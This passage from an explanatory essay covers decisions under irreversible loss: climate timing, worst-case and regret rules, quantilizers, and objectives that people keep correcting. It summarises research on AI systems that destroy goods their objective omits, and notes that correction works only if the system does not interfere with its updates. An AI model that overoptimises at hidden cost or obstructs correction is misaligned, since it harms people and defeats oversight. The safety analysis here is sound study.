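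Not building can also cause permanent losses, such as the death of a child from a waterborne disease while a city studies its wetland. The OECD finds that both acting on climate change and delaying can cause permanent losses, since nobody can recover money spent on controlling emissions or undo the warming that delay causes. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting to cut emissions can be best if people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, but early cuts are better if people learn slowly and tipping points may be close. The paper adds that studies with realistic assumptions usually favour acting early.

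The argument is also less simple when a planner chooses how much forest to clear rather than whether to clear it. A planner that expects to learn soon can adjust later, which might be a reason to clear more now. Larry Epstein and others derived conditions under which the prospect of learning leads to less caution. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) reply in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that failing to meet the conditions for caution does not prove caution wrong. They found two real exceptions, but consider them special and probably unimportant in practice.

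There is little evidence on how much waiting is worth. The OECD describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, which found that uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count benefits to other countries and how fast the price of forest will rise. A planner with poor accounting prices would therefore probably gain more from correcting them than from calculating more precisely when to wait.

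### Choosing a plan without knowing the elasticity

When a choice cannot wait, the planner needs a rule for choosing under uncertainty. The table compares three plans under the two measured elasticities, using the same welfare formula as before, with a weight of 0.1 on nature. Regret is how far a plan's welfare falls below that of the best plan for the true elasticity.

| Plan | Welfare if σ is 1.7 | Welfare if σ is 0.4 | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
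|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change (C = 1, E = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7.0 |
| Moderate (C = 3, E = 0.6) | 2.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| Drastic (C = 10, E = 0.05) | 8.0 | 0.23 | 4.1 | 0.23 | 1.6 |

A planner that maximises average welfare would choose the drastic plan, and would switch only if it gave the lower elasticity a probability of at least about 76 per cent. Averaging over elasticities therefore does not guarantee caution. The choice depends on how the planner weighs gains against losses. If it maximises the average logarithm of welfare instead, so that halving welfare cancels out doubling it, it would choose the moderate plan.

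A planner that looks only at the worst case would choose the moderate plan. This rule needs no probabilities, but its choice depends entirely on the most pessimistic assumption included. If designers add an elasticity of zero to the list, welfare becomes the smaller of C and E, and the moderate plan scores 0.6. The planner would then change nothing, however unlikely an elasticity of zero was.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if people know nothing about how an AI system will pursue its objective, a worst-case rule would require them to switch it off immediately, so they would gain nothing from it. This is because the system might destroy a great deal of something the objective omits for a trivial gain in something it includes.

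Minimising the largest regret also needs no probabilities. In the table it favours the drastic plan, because missing out on a welfare of 8 would be the largest regret. In climate policy the same rule favours caution. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) built 100 climate-economy models from published assumptions about growth, warming, damage and the cost of cutting emissions. They worked out the best policy for each model and tested each policy in all 100.

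Rennels and colleagues found that the policy with the smallest maximum regret stops all net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. A policy that maximises average welfare, with equal weight on every model, does so nearly 30 years later. Emitting 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much caused about four times as much regret, on average, as emitting 500 billion tonnes too little, and about fifteen times as much in the worst cases. The highest regrets came from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth. They did not let the policies change as people learn which model is right.

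### Picking at random among good plans

Each of these rules chooses the plan with the best score, which is risky if the score is wrong. Cross and colleagues show that if people regard no state of the world as perfect, an objective can agree with them about all but one of a million states and still lead to the worst one. They see this as a reason to limit how hard AI systems optimise, for example by building quantilizers.

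Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilizers in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a human might take, with likelier actions weighted more heavily. It ranks the actions by its objective and picks one at random from the top 10 per cent or top 1 per cent.

Suppose human economists are equally likely to propose any of 1,000 plans. One plan would destroy a fishery at a cost of 5,000, but the objective omits the fishery and ranks this plan first. A maximiser would choose it every time. Economists would choose it once in 1,000 times, for an expected cost of 5. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 100 plans would choose it once in 100 times, for an expected cost of 50. Taylor proved that, in general, picking at random from the top 10 per cent has an expected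 cost of at most ten times that of the base distribution. This bound holds even if designers know nothing about the elasticity of substitution.

The protection is only as good as the base distribution. If a twentieth of human plans drain a wetland and the objective rewards draining, half of the quantilizer's choices could drain one. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers also behave poorly when they choose repeatedly, which matters a good deal when losses are permanent. A quantilizer with a 1 per cent chance of destroying the fishery each year has a 63 per cent chance of destroying it over a century, compared with about 10 per cent for the economists, whose chance is 0.1 per cent a year.

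### Objectives that people keep correcting

The regular updates described earlier were paired with a rule that held everything outside the objective constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that updates can guarantee improvement without this rule, even when the system is free to reduce things its current objective omits.

At each update, people include in the system's objective only the things they value most then, relative to the resources each one takes. The system must also reliably avoid waste, so that it reduces an omitted good only to obtain more of an included one. Near the present state, every such exchange gives people something they value more than what they lose.

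The earlier region has 20 units of farm and 80 of forest. Welfare is the square root of their product, so it is highest when the land is evenly divided. People tell the planner to increase farmland. If it converts 10 units a year, it reaches an even division in the third year, and people then tell it to stop.

The guarantee holds only close to the present state, so the planner must stay close to it until the next update. If it converted 70 units in the first year, the region would have 90 units of farm and 10 of forest, and welfare would fall from 40 to 30. The proof also assumes that people know what they value most, that their values and the limits on resources change smoothly, and that the system does not interfere with the updates.

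In this model, people can correct an overshoot at the next update, because resources can move back as easily as they moved forward. If the forest cannot regrow, the new objective can only prevent further clearing. After an extinction, people can add the species to the objective, but no plan can score higher by protecting it.

Updates can still help if the planner moves slowly enough. In the earlier fishery example, the stock was 700 tonnes and would collapse below 300. If the planner may reduce the stock by at most 50 tonnes between yearly reviews, people will have at least seven reviews before it falls to 300. But they would have to count the fish, because the catch can stay normal for 19 years after the decline begins. If nobody knows where the threshold is, no speed is certain to be safe, but moving slowly gives people more time to find it.

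### The case against precaution

Critics of precaution point out that blocking a project means losing its benefits. Suppose the forest has only a 1 per cent chance of being irreplaceable. Waiting for certainty is worth 0.2, so if delay costs 1, the planner should clear the forest now. If it refused 100 such projects, it would forgo gains of 1,000 to avoid an expected loss of 30. Those gains might include schools, clinics and clean water.

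People have also preserved resources that turned out to be replaceable. Gollier recounts that in the late seventeenth century, the French administration expanded its oak forests so that the navy could build ships two centuries later. Steel then replaced oak. Planting the oaks may still have been reasonable, since nobody in the seventeenth century could have counted on steel. But a planner that assumes present needs will last may spend a lot on protecting the wrong things.

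The argument for waiting can also work against conservation. The OECD describes a survey by Corrigan and colleagues of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. To commit immediately, without another year to learn about the benefits, people wanted compensation worth more than 75 per cent of what they would pay for the improvement. A rule that favours delay under uncertainty could therefore postpone the cleanup of a lake as well as the clearing of a forest.

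These criticisms are strongest when the possible loss is modest, or when poor people bear the cost of delay. They are much weaker for something like a stable climate, where the possible loss may be hundreds of times the gain. If the loss in the forest example were 3,000 instead of 30, a 1 per cent chance of it would make waiting worth about 30 more than clearing now, three times the gain from clearing.
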